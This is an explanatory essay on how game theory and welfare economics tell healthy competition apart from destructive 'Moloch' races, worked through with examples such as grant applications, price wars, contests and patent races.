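# Healthy competition and destructive races: how game theory tells them apart

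## What do people mean by healthy competition and by "Moloch"?

Competition is a situation in which several parties want something that they cannot all have in full, such as customers, medals, territory or a research grant. Economists mostly regard it as useful. Firms that compete for buyers have a reason to lower prices and improve their products, and Nguyen (2026), in an essay for the Bennett School at Cambridge, gives the usual argument that competition helps to allocate resources efficiently and pushes people to do their best. But some competitions can harm everyone involved. Countries in an arms race can spend heavily on weapons for decades and end up no safer. Fish farmers on a shared lake can foul the water they all depend on. Writers on technology and catastrophic risk often call such cases "Moloch", after a god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children. A more formal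 name is the multipolar trap.

Governments use antitrust law to keep firms competing and treaties to stop countries from arming, so it matters which kind of competition they are dealing with. Much of the vocabulary for telling the kinds apart comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It also helps to distinguish the rivals, who compete, from the outsiders, meaning everyone else the competition affects, such as buyers or the general public.

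### Grant applications as a trap

Ruby and Ravid give a simple example in *Moloch*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Scientists spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with colleagues who do the same, while the amount of grant money does not change.

Suppose two equally good scientists, A and B, apply for a single grant worth 300 hours of research to the winner. Each can spend either 40 or 100 hours on the application. If they spend the same amount of time, each has an even chance of winning. If one spends 100 hours and the other 40, the one who spends 100 wins three times out of four. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. Here it is the scientist's chance of winning times 300, minus the hours spent on the application. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

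| | B spends 40 hours | B spends 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 40 hours | 110, 110 | 35, 125 |
| A spends 100 hours | 125, 35 | 50, 50 |

If B spends 40 hours, A gets 110 from a short application and 125 from a long one. If B spends 100 hours, A gets 35 from a short application and 50 from a long one. Either way, the long application is better for A by 15 hours, and the same holds for B. So both spend 100 hours and end with 50 each.

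That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet if both cut back to 40 hours, each would have 110 instead of 50 and the same even chance of the grant. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A game with these payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting (here, writing the long application) whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two prisoners under pressure to inform on each other. Each gets a lighter sentence by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and fare worse than if they had both kept quiet.

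The trouble comes from an external effect, a gain or loss that a choice causes for someone other than the chooser. A's extra 60 hours of writing raise A's chance of the grant by a quarter, which is worth 75 hours, so A comes out 15 ahead. But B's chance falls by the same amount, and A has no reason to count B's loss of 75 hours. When both scientists do the extra writing, each gains 15 hours from their own choice and loses 75 from the other's, so both end up 60 hours worse off.

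Neither can cut back alone without falling from 50 to 35. Ruby and Ravid add that a scientist who refused to take part would soon lose the position to someone who took part. A promise wouldn't help much either, because it wouldn't change the payoffs in the table. If A and B agreed to cap their writing at 40 hours, each would still have an incentive worth 15 hours to go over, and would know that the other did too. A penalty worth more than 15 hours would change the payoffs, but somebody would have to catch the offender, and writing hours are hard to check.

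A funder is in a better position because it can count applications. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six a year from any one lead researcher, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*. The agency's stated aims were fairness and originality, at a time when AI can write proposals. Saving scientists' time was not a stated aim. Still, the cap is a common rule, a limit that binds every rival at once, and the number of applications seems to matter. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists and found that the time spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won, but that those who submitted more proposals got more money. Submitting another application may therefore help more than spending another week polishing one, though a survey cannot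 rule out that the strongest scientists need fewer hours.

### How much real grant writing wastes

The average proposal in the von Hippels' survey took its lead researcher 116 hours and its co-investigators another 55. Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, surveyed applicants for Austrian energy-research grants and estimated that each proposal took about 50 working days. Given the success rate, that came to about 300 person-days per funded proposal. Over 90% of the researchers thought they spent too much time applying for grants.

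Whether the time is wasted is harder to say. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, worked it out for a large field of scientists whose ideas differ in value. In their model a scientist with an idea of value v picks the proposal strength x that maximizes

(v₀ + v)·η(x) − (1 − k)·c(v, x)

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of that strength wins, and c(v, x) is the research given up to write it. v₀ stands for private rewards such as promotion or prestige, and k is the share of the cost that the scientist recovers because writing sharpens the idea. When a funder can support only a few proposals, the value of the research lost to writing can come close to that of all the research the grants pay for. If private rewards are also strong, the program as a whole can set science back. Gross and Bergstrom chose their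 numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the model shows only that losses on this scale are possible.

It does predict, apparently correctly, that effort depends on the value and number of grants and hardly at all on the application form. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on their proposals than before.

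The European Research Council's latest call for early-career grants drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the year before, and Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) gives the number of awards as 373, down from 421. Part of the rise comes from a change in eligibility, since the council now admits researchers up to ten years past the doctorate instead of seven. But the council's president, Maria Leptin, also pointed to language models, which let applicants write and format proposals much faster. If Gross and Bergstrom are right, scientists will spend the time they save on writing more proposals or better ones.

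*Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) questions whether time spent on fundraising is a pure loss, since scientists with a great idea might spend longer seeking money, win more of it and then do more research. Gross and Bergstrom's model also includes a benefit of this kind. A good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one, so the proposals help reviewers find the good ideas, and the average quality of the winning projects rises as grants become scarcer. The table above leaves this out because A and B are equally good, so the funder learns nothing from their contest. When scientists are unequal, the public does benefit from the applicants' effort, but the benefit may not be large enough to justify it.

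### Where the name comes from

In *Howl* (1956), the poet Allen Ginsberg addresses Moloch as a monster of factories, banks and armies, "whose blood is running money". In *Meditations on Moloch*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2014) reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them. Alexander thinks capitalism, which many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be, is only part of the answer. He uses the demon as a metaphor. He argues that talking about a system, such as an arms race, as if it were a person makes people notice how little it resembles one, because nobody is in charge of it.

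In Alexander's general account, parties compete for some X and get a chance to "throw some other value under the bus for improved X". Those who take the chance do well, and those who refuse drop out. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the other value is gone. For the grant writers, X is funding and the value they give up is time for research. Alexander also claims that in a sufficiently intense competition this continues until nothing is left to give up, but one can accept his description of the trap without accepting that forecast.

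The first of his fourteen examples is the prisoner's dilemma, and several others are the same game with more players. Each fish farmer on a lake saves money by not using a filter, whatever the others do, but the fish die when nobody uses one. Families take on a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the houses they would have had anyway. Governments cut taxes and regulation to lure businesses from one another. This is the original race to the bottom, in which rivals match each other's cuts in something of value until none has an advantage. Arms races are also the same game if each country would rather be armed even if its neighbor were not.

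Other examples on the list work differently, so people could escape them in a different way. Alexander writes that scientists would adopt better statistical methods if everyone else did, but no one wants to go first and publish duller results. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each party prefers to cooperate if the others will and to defect if they won't. He also imagines a country where all citizens give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because everyone has orders to kill anyone who stops. If they all stopped together, nobody would have any reason to start again. In both cases, a believable promise to change together would be enough, but the grant writers would break such a promise at once.

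In the dollar auction, two people bid for a dollar, and the loser also has to pay their bid. Whoever is behind would rather bid a little more than pay and get nothing, so the bidding can climb far past a dollar. Someone who knew this in advance would do best to stay out. In three of the examples, nobody chooses a strategy: rats breed until they have eaten their island bare, farming peoples displace hunter-gatherers, and cancer cells outgrow healthy ones. In these cases, whatever reproduces fastest spreads, and cells cannot agree to limit their growth. When politicians compete for campaign money by giving government handouts to corporations, the bill goes mainly to taxpayers, who are outside the competition.

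"Moloch" is a broader term than "prisoner's dilemma." Ruby and Ravid define Moloch as a bad Nash equilibrium that no individual can escape. Most people use "multipolar trap" in a similar way, to mean that competition keeps all rivals in an outcome they would leave together but none can leave alone.

### Boeree's distinction

The best-known attempt to describe healthy competition, as opposed to Moloch, comes from Liv Boeree, a former poker champion with a degree in astrophysics who now makes films and podcasts about game theory and technology. In her 2023 TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, carmakers compete to build safer cars and solar firms to build more efficient panels, and everybody benefits in the long run. Her examples of harmful competition are social media influencers who compete with beauty filters and news outlets that compete with headlines that frighten or anger people.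 An influencer who uses a filter gets more likes until the others use it too. Then the advantage is gone, and both influencers and followers feel worse about their own faces.

She has distinguished healthy from unhealthy competition in two ways. On the podcast Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she called competition neutral in itself and unhealthy when it creates negative externalities, meaning harm to people outside the competition. She prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy" to "positive-sum" and "negative-sum" partly because the sum terms annoy game theorists, for whom a sum covers only the players' payoffs. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she said competition is by and large healthy if what rewards the individual player is also good for the whole. Her examples were the Olympics, where the number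 of medals is fixed but the whole world gets to watch, and the rival teams at CERN that raced to find the Higgs boson and then checked each other's results.

The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that the Olympics also have doping. Athletes would be better off if nobody took drugs, but each has a reason to take them. Boeree agreed. A single competition can be healthy in one respect and a trap in another, so it is often more useful to ask about a particular way of competing than about a whole industry or sport.

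Both of Boeree's tests depend on somebody deciding what counts as good for the whole. She admits this and says that deciding takes moral philosophy or some way of measuring, though she thinks most people can tell a good outcome from a bad one by intuition. Intuition may be enough for beauty filters, but it helps less where some people gain and others lose.

Her tests also conflict with the definition of a trap more often than one might expect. Poker is a ruthless, zero-sum game among the players, but as she told the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree*, everyone at the table has opted in and there is little harm to the wider world. Car safety is a more awkward case. If every carmaker adds a costly safety feature to win customers from the others, and market shares end up unchanged, the carmakers' payoffs could look just like those in the grant table. All of them would have made more money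 if none had added the feature, but any carmaker without it would have lost customers to the rest. This fits the definition of a multipolar trap, yet the competition is healthy by Boeree's test because drivers survive crashes that would once have killed them.

Greenberg touched on the same difficulty when he called the prisoner's dilemma an odd example, since perhaps we want the prisoners to go to jail. Their failure to cooperate is bad for them but may be good for everybody else. An ordinary price war also hurts the competitors and helps others, because every seller would prefer higher prices but none can raise them alone, and buyers benefit. Price wars and arms races are both bad equilibria for the competitors, so telling them apart requires a further criterion that includes the effects on people who are not competing.

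## Why can a price war hurt the sellers and help everyone else?

Whether a price war is bad depends on whose welfare one counts. The joint optimum is the outcome that is best for the rivals as a group, while the social optimum is the outcome that is best when outsiders count too. For grant writers the two may be close, since the public probably gains little from longer applications. They tend to be further apart in a market, because the buyers, who pay for the sellers' profits, are outsiders.

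### A price war in numbers

Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer the same product. Each unit costs 4 to make, and each seller can charge either 10 or 8. A hundred buyers want one unit each and will pay either price. Another 20 will pay at most 9 for a unit, so they buy only at 8. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. In each cell below, A's profit comes first.

| | B charges 10 | B charges 8 |
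|---|---|---|
| A charges 10 | 300, 300 | 0, 480 |
| A charges 8 | 480, 0 | 240, 240 |

If both sellers charge 10, together they earn 6 on each of 100 units, or 600 in total. If both charge 8, they earn 4 on each of 120 units, or 480 in total. If only one charges 8, that seller earns the whole 480.

Like the grant applications, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns more by charging 8, whatever the other does, so both charge 8 and earn 240 each when they could have earned 300. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff's Econlib article on the prisoner's dilemma gives a similar example, with invented profits for Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Each company makes 10 million dollars a month if both keep prices high and 9 million if both cut them. If only one cuts, it makes 12 million and the other makes 7 million.

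The table leaves out the buyers. The 100 regular buyers save 2 each, or 200 in total. The 20 new buyers pay 8 for something worth 9 to them, so they gain 1 each, or 20 in total. The price war costs the sellers 120 and gives the buyers 220, so sellers and buyers together gain 100.

All of that 100 comes from the extra sales. The 200 that regular buyers save is 200 that the sellers lose, so it cancels out. But each of the 20 additional units is worth 9 to its buyer and costs 4 to make, a gain of 5 per unit. The joint optimum is for both sellers to charge 10 and sell 100 units, while the social optimum is for buyers to get all 120 units.

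If the sellers could agree to keep the price at 10, they would escape the price war at the buyers' expense, which is the main reason competition law forbids most such agreements. Dixit and Nalebuff point out that collusion generally costs consumers more than it adds to profits. A firm that cheats on a price agreement therefore often benefits the rest of society.

### When the extra sales do harm

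Now suppose that every unit also harms people who neither make it nor buy it, perhaps through smoke from the factory. Call the harm h per unit. The price war adds 20 units and therefore 20h of harm, so the change in total welfare is

−120 + 220 − 20h = 100 − 20h

The total rises if h is below 5 and falls if h is above 5, because an extra unit is worth 5 more to its buyer than it costs the seller to make. At h = 7, for example, the neighbors lose 140 and the total falls by 40.

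The sellers' profits don't depend on h, so they fight the same price war whether it helps or harms society, and you can't tell which from the table of their profits alone.

Maurice Stucke (2008), in *Better Competition Advocacy*, contrasts firms that rig bids to supply milk with a cartel of cigarette makers, "where a reduction in output may be desirable". He does not want prosecutors to spare the cigarette cartel, since they have to apply the law as it stands. But the economic effects differ, because higher milk prices make some people go without something useful, while higher cigarette prices reduce the smoke that bystanders breathe.

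A cartel would still choose the right price only by coincidence. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* explains that a competitive market always produces too much of a harmful by-product, while a market without competition may produce too much or too little. In the example, the sellers would like to charge 10 whether h is 7 or 3. That price holds sales at 100 units, which is better than selling 120 if h is 7 but worse if h is 3.

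The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a more direct remedy in 1920, a tax equal to the harm that one more unit does. With a tax of 7, each unit would cost a seller 11, so nobody would offer it for 8. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the state need not set a tax if the law makes clear who has the right to the air and bargaining costs nothing, because the factory and its neighbors can then agree on the best level of smoke themselves. Such bargaining is plausible between two neighboring firms but much less so in a city of a million people.

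Pigou's tax can also go wrong if the sellers do not compete. Suppose h is 3 and a single firm owns both businesses. Under a tax of 3, it earns 300 by charging 10 and only 120 by charging 8, so it charges 10 and sells 100 units. It does not make the other 20 units, even though each would be worth 9 to a buyer and cost society only 7, including the harm.

### Losses through prices and real external costs

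Undercutting resembles the grant writers' behavior because it hurts the rival more than it helps the seller who does it. If A alone drops its price from 10 to 8, A gains 180 and B loses 300. The difference is that buyers gain 220, so the total rises by 100.

Economists call B's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning a loss that reaches someone through a change in prices. The profit B used to make has gone partly to A and partly to the buyers, so their gains match B's loss when everyone's gains and losses are added up. When smoke makes people ill, nobody receives the health they lose, so their loss is a real external cost and has to be counted in the total.

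Economists took some time to see this. Margolis, in a discussion of network effects, recalls that they once wanted to tax every industry whose costs rise as it grows and subsidize every industry whose costs fall. But if a growing industry bids up the price of steel, other steel users lose and steelmakers gain. The early twentieth-century debate eventually separated such price effects from real ones, which removed the general case for such taxes.

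A loss through prices can still ruin someone. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2022) imagine Ann, who grows red apples, and Bob, who grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion. Ann, who has no savings, loses her only income and starves, while Bob does better. No market has failed in the economist's sense, because both before and after the change, nobody could gain without someone else losing. The philosopher Joseph Heath, whose theory of business ethics they criticize, holds that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh such harms. Endörfer and Larue answer that in their example, Bob's gain is the only benefit to weigh against Ann's death.

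The example assumes that buyers gain nothing from the change, which is odd because they chose to switch to blue apples. But even if they did gain, it is hard to believe that a slightly nicer apple would make up for a starved grower. The usual reply is that the state should look after Ann and leave the price of apples alone, but this is a good reply only where the state does look after her.

### What has to be true for competition to work

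The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is the most precise statement of when competition serves the common good. *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives this version: if all people and firms are selfish and take prices as given, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market while everyone does the best they can for themselves. Pareto optimal means that no Pareto improvement remains.

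The proof is short if one looks only at firms. Let p be the list of prices, all of them positive. Let yₖ be firm k's plan, with outputs counted as positive and inputs as negative, so that its profit is p·yₖ. In equilibrium each firm has chosen the plan ŷₖ that earns the most at those prices. Now suppose that some other set of plans zₖ would give the economy more of one good without less of any other and without more inputs. Because every price is positive, the new plans must be worth more in total:

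Σ p·zₖ > Σ p·ŷₖ

But then at least one firm would earn more from its zₖ than from its ŷₖ, which contradicts the assumption that ŷₖ was its most profitable plan. So no such set of plans exists.

Each step relies on a condition that real markets can break, and the full theorem, with consumers in it, needs buyers who know what they are getting. The conditions therefore also work as a list of ways in which competition can fail:

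- There are no external effects. If one firm's smoke damages another firm's goods, the first can maximize its profit and still leave the two of them worse off together than they need be.
- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is large enough to move them. Sellers who can hold the price at 10 in the example above cost society 100.
- Markets are complete, so everything that people care about has a price. Clean air usually has none. Private firms also provide too little of public goods such as lighthouses, since ships that don't pay can see the light too.
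- Buyers are informed. A seller who alone knows that a product is inferior can charge the price of a good one, and competition may then reward the worst product (a later section takes up such hidden quality).

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends the theorem to economies with AI agents and also uses it to diagnose problems by identifying which condition fails. One condition of the extended theorem is that nobody changes other people's beliefs or wants without compensation or some form of governance. The ordinary theorem takes people's wants as fixed, and a standard complaint is that advertising creates them.

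The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two sellers who set their own prices are not price takers, yet if they undercut each other until the price reaches 8, everyone who values the product above its cost gets one. So when a condition fails, there is reason to look for harm, but the failure doesn't prove there is any.

### Fisher's two assumptions

Long before economists proved the theorem, Irving Fisher (1907), in *Why Has the Doctrine of Laissez Faire Been Abandoned?*, reduced the case for leaving markets alone to two propositions. The first is that each person is the best judge of their own interest and will pursue it. The second is that when everyone does this, they also secure the greatest well-being for society. Fisher, an economist at Yale, thought both were false as general rules.

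He answered the first with the example of drinkers who don't know what is good for them, or who know and can't stop. He answered the second with a theater on fire. Each person is more likely to survive by pushing ahead, but doing so pushes others back, and fewer people get out when everybody pushes. He also described a factory owner in Pittsburgh who burned soft coal because the owner would have paid for cleaner fuel while the city got most of the benefit. Landlords likewise took precautions against fires spreading into their buildings, but not against fires spreading from them to their neighbors.

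Fisher also thought price wars could hurt buyers in the end. Suppose it costs a railroad one cent to carry a ton for a mile, but the railroad must charge two cents to also cover the interest on the money that built the line. Any railroad can win traffic by charging a little under two cents. The others have to follow, and the undercutting continues until the rate is close to one cent. Shippers enjoy the low rate, but nobody will pay for a new line.

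The same could happen to the two sellers above. If each also owed 270 in interest, each would make 30 at the high price and lose 30 at the low one. Eventually one would probably give up, and the survivor could go back to charging 10. The buyers' gain of 220 would last only as long as the price war. This is a serious worry for railroads, where nearly all the spending is upfront, but a minor one for market stalls.

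A century later, Stucke used Fisher's two assumptions as a test for competition policy in *Is competition always good?*, a 2013 post on Oxford University Press's blog. He argues that competition benefits society when people can judge what serves their interest and when individual interests agree with collective ones. He thinks both assumptions often hold, but gives credit cards as a case where the first fails. If customers are overconfident and lack willpower, card companies may compete to find better ways of exploiting them.

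For the second, Stucke offers Wall Street traders who reportedly boost their testosterone to gain an edge, which disappears once the others do it too. The evidence is thin. One study found that traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high, but that does not show that injections would help. Stucke's own university is a better example. It planned a $45 million football practice building to attract recruits, and several rival universities then planned more expensive ones.

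The second assumption is ambiguous because "collective" can mean the rivals or everybody. In a price war, each seller's interest conflicts with the sellers' collective interest, and buyers benefit from that conflict. The assumption therefore works as a test only if the collective includes outsiders. Even then, it comes close to the circular claim that competition is good for society when it is good for society. The conditions of the welfare theorem are more useful because we can check them, for example by finding out whether a factory emits smoke or whether buyers know what they are buying.

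Some of the disagreement is about the word "competition". In a 2022 article carried by Competition Policy International, the economist Diane Coyle objected that *Competition Overdose*, a later book by Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, uses the word to mean a race to the bottom. She wrote that, to an economist, a market dominated by a few firms is by definition not competitive, so it is strange to blame competition for what happens there. That is a fair point about concentrated markets, but it doesn't apply to the theater fire, where there are plenty of competitors.

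### Is adding up gains and losses enough?

The price war came out as beneficial overall because the buyers gained more than the sellers lost. Nicholas Kaldor defended this kind of comparison in 1939, arguing that economists could approve the repeal of England's tariffs on grain because the winners could in theory have compensated the losers. In the example, buyers could pay the sellers 120 and still be 100 ahead, but Kaldor's test doesn't require them to pay anything. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics cites Ian Little's objection that such a test would approve a change that made the richest man in England a billion pounds richer at other people's expense, as long as they lost less than he gained. Tibor Scitovsky also found that the test can contradict itself by ranking each of two situations above the other.

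One response is to give more weight to money in the hands of people who need it, though economics cannot determine how much more. If the sellers were poor farmers and the buyers were wealthy, the price war would count as a loss once a dollar to a farmer mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a dollar to a buyer (220 divided by 120).

Asking only for Pareto optimality, instead of adding up gains and losses, does not solve the problem either. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, notes that a society in which a dictator takes everything beyond what keeps the slaves alive may be Pareto optimal, since any change that helped the slaves would make the dictator worse off. A second welfare theorem shows that, under stricter conditions, a society can reach almost any Pareto-optimal outcome by first transferring wealth and then letting markets work. But Endörfer and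 Larue observe that these transfers create losers, so anyone who relies on them can no longer defend the market on the ground that everybody gains.

Others doubt that only welfare should count. In *Rival views of economic competition*, Ergen and Kohl (2020) reviewed 1,117 works of economics and social science and found six grounds on which people praise or condemn competition: economic welfare, social order, distribution, freedom, human character and the harm that people do to one another. A surplus of 100 would do little to persuade someone who believes that constant rivalry makes people worse.

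A different problem is that the sums take buyers' choices as evidence of what is good for them. Hammond calls this an ethical value judgment, and one that governments reject when they ban narcotics or make children go to school. Fisher borrowed a pair of terms from Vilfredo Pareto to make the distinction: for an addict, opium has plenty of "ophelimity", the power to satisfy a desire, and no utility. In the price-war example, let v be what an extra unit is really worth to the person who buys it. The change in total welfare is then

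20 × (v − 4 − h)

With v = 9 and no harm to outsiders, the price war produces the same gain of 100 as before. If the product is a cigarette that leaves its buyer no better off, v is 0 and the price war produces a net loss of 80, even if no smoke reaches anyone else.

Dropping the assumption has dangers too, because somebody then has to decide what people ought to want. Fisher, who divided the world into the educated and the ignorant, was confident that the educated should decide and should dominate the ignorant.

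People's choices can also be a poor guide to what benefits them, even when they know exactly what they are doing. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used real incentives to measure what TikTok and Instagram are worth to college students. The standard measure, which assumes that everyone else stays on the platform, was positive. The total was negative once it included the harm a platform can do to people who are not on it, and some active users would prefer that the platform did not exist.

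Each student is acting sensibly, because being on the platform is better than being off it as long as the others are there. Their use of it therefore doesn't show whether they want to live in a world with it. Data on two apps from a sample of students can't establish how common such products are, but the researchers found a similar pattern for phones. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the work, reports that 91% of iPhone owners would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year.

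## When do rivals spend more on winning than society gains?

In a price war, most of what the sellers lose goes to their buyers. When people compete for grants, the hours they spend on applications don't go to anyone else. The same is true when two sides in a lawsuit hire more lawyers, or when cities spend millions on Olympic bids. Economists call this kind of competition a contest. Each party spends effort or money to raise its chance of winning a prize, which lowers the others' chances. Whether a contest does harm depends on how much the rivals spend and how much their effort benefits everyone else.

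### How much do rivals spend?

The standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, works like a raffle. Each rival buys tickets for a dollar apiece, and one ticket wins a prize worth V. A rival who spends x while the others together spend S wins with probability x/(x + S), so the expected gain is

V·x/(x + S) − x

Spending a little more raises the chance of winning by S/(x + S)² per dollar. It pays to keep buying until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected winnings:

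V·S/(x + S)² = 1

If there are n identical rivals, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so S = (n − 1)x and x + S = nx. Putting these into the condition gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

for each rival, and n times as much, or (n − 1)V/n, for all of them together.

Two rivals competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Ten rivals spend only 9 each, but their total is 90, and each gains just 1 on average. Corchón points out in the survey *The theory of contests* that identical rivals would all be better off without the contest, since each spends only to keep the chance of winning they would have had anyway.

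When two rivals value a prize differently, the one who values it more will spend more and win more often. If that rival values it at least 2.4 times as much as the other does, that rival does better in the contest than in a coin toss for the prize. A contest can therefore help the prize reach the person with the most use for it, much as grant competitions help funders find the better ideas.

The raffle is only one kind of contest. In Tullock's general version, rival i wins with probability

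xᵢʳ/(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures contest sensitivity, which is how strongly the chance of winning responds to extra effort. When r is 1, this is the raffle. When r is 2, a rival who spends twice as much as the only other one is four times as likely to win. When r is 0, everyone has the same chance whatever they spend. The same steps as before show that each rival spends r(n − 1)V/n² and that the total is r(n − 1)V/n. For a prize of 100, the totals are:

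| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rivals | 0 | 25 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 rivals | 0 | 45 | 90 | 99 |

Nobody spends anything on a pure lottery, because effort can't improve the odds. In the grant example, the scientist who spent 100 hours had three-to-one odds of beating the one who spent 40, which corresponds to an r of about 1.2. If both could choose any number of hours, each would spend about 90 hours pursuing a grant worth 300.

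The formula stops working once total spending reaches the value of the prize, which happens when r equals n/(n − 1). That is 2 for two rivals and about 1.1 for ten. In a more sensitive contest, the rivals' expected gains are zero, so on average they spend as much as the prize is worth, according to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). The percentages also assume that the tenth hour of effort costs no more than the first. If people tire, or if the best lawyers are already busy, extra effort costs more, and the share of the prize that rivals spend grows with the size of the prize, according to *Success functions in large contests* (2024).

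### What is the effort worth to everyone else?

A contest that uses up 90% of its prize sounds terrible, but outsiders may benefit from the effort. Suppose each unit of effort costs a rival 1 and is worth s to outsiders. Somebody gets the prize in any case, so the rivals as a group lose their total effort X, while outsiders gain sX. The change in total welfare is

sX − X = (s − 1)X

The contest is wasteful if s, the value to outsiders of each unit spent, is below 1, and useful if s is above 1. With ten rivals in the raffle, total spending X is 90. Society loses 90 if s is 0, loses 45 if s is 0.5 and gains 90 if s is 2. As with the smoke in the price war, the rivals behave the same way in all three cases, and they would always like to agree to spend nothing.

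When two importers lobby for the only license to sell sugar, their lobbying gives outsiders almost nothing, so s is close to 0. If they instead bribe the official who grants the license, the bribe is a transfer to the official, and the harm comes from the decision it buys. The value of s can also be negative, for example when companies racing to release a technology skip tests that would have protected the public. A later section examines this case for AI.

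A higher contest sensitivity raises X but leaves s alone. It makes a wasteful contest more wasteful and a useful one more useful.

The test treats every unit of effort as equally valuable, but the first team to work on a problem usually contributes more than the tenth. A contest can therefore be worthwhile overall, with s above 1 on average, even though the last few units of effort are worth less than the resources they use. Research often follows this pattern.

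### Races to invent

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled a race for a patent. Each firm pays for a research program, and the more it spends, the sooner it is likely to succeed. The first to finish wins the whole prize. A firm's chance of winning is its rate of progress divided by the combined rate of all firms, so the race resembles Tullock's raffle, except that more spending also brings the invention forward. When more firms join, each spends less, but the invention still tends to arrive earlier.

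Loury found two kinds of waste even when the prize is worth exactly as much to the winner as the invention is to society. Each firm spends too much because it ignores how its progress reduces the other firms' chances, and too many firms enter the race.

To see how the second kind arises, suppose an invention would be worth 100 to society. Each research team costs 15 and has an independent 50% chance of success. If several teams succeed, one of them gets a patent worth 100 at random.

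The first team produces an expected benefit of 50. A second raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 50% to 75%, which adds 25, more than the team's cost of 15. A third raises the chance only to 87.5%, which adds 12.5, so society would do best to stop at two. The third team enters anyway, because a one-in-three share of a prize that somebody will win with probability 87.5% is worth about 29 to it. Teams keep joining until there are six, since a seventh could expect only 14. The six cost 90 and produce an expected benefit of 98, for a net gain of 8, compared with 45 for two teams.

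Some duplication is sensible because any one team may fail, but competition can produce far too much of it. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches the same conclusion with a probability model. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research in total even while each firm spends too little, because the firms repeat each other's work.

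### Business stealing

Of the 29 that the third team expects to win, 12.5 comes from the higher chance of an invention. The rest, nearly 17, comes from a reduction in the other two teams' expected winnings, an effect economists call business stealing.

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) introduced the term and applied it to ordinary markets. In their model, each firm pays a set-up cost and then sells the same product for more than it costs to make one more unit. A new firm takes some sales from existing firms, which cut their output. Society therefore gains the newcomer's profit minus the value of the output that the others no longer make. The newcomer considers only its profit, so too many firms enter and pay the set-up cost.

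With a straight-line demand curve and firms that choose how much to produce, far more firms can enter than is best for society. Seven enter when the best number is three, and 26 enter when it is eight. The monetary loss is less dramatic, at 7.8% of the most that the market could provide in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

Entry can also be too low. A new restaurant may take customers from its neighbors but also offer food that nobody else in town cooks, and diners may value that food at more than they pay for it. Mankiw and Whinston show that this benefit from variety can outweigh business stealing. Some newcomers even bring their rivals more business. In that case too few firms enter, as Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras prove in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014).

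### Knowledge that spreads to other firms

Inventors rarely get all the benefit of what they invent. Buyers often pay less than a new drug or machine is worth to them, and other firms learn from it. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when a firm's research helps others that did not pay for it.

Suppose the invention in the example is worth 1,000 to society while the patent is still worth only 100. The same six teams enter, because their own prospects have not changed. But the sixth team raises the chance of success by one sixty-fourth, which is now worth almost 16 to society and just covers the team's cost of 15. Six is therefore the best number of teams for society, though it was four too many in the original example. If the invention were worth 2,000, a seventh team would also benefit society, but nobody would start one because the patent would still be worth only 100.

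Whether companies do too much research or too little therefore depends on which is larger, business stealing or spillovers. The two are hard to separate in data because a firm can be both a source of ideas and a competitor. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close firms are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and how close they are in the market, based on the industries they sell in. A carmaker and a maker of medical scanners might both patent sensors but share no customers. If the scanner company does more research, the carmaker may learn from it without losing sales.

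A simple correlation could mislead, because a promising new technology might make all the firms in a field spend more on research and do better. The researchers therefore used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that spillovers were larger than business stealing and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

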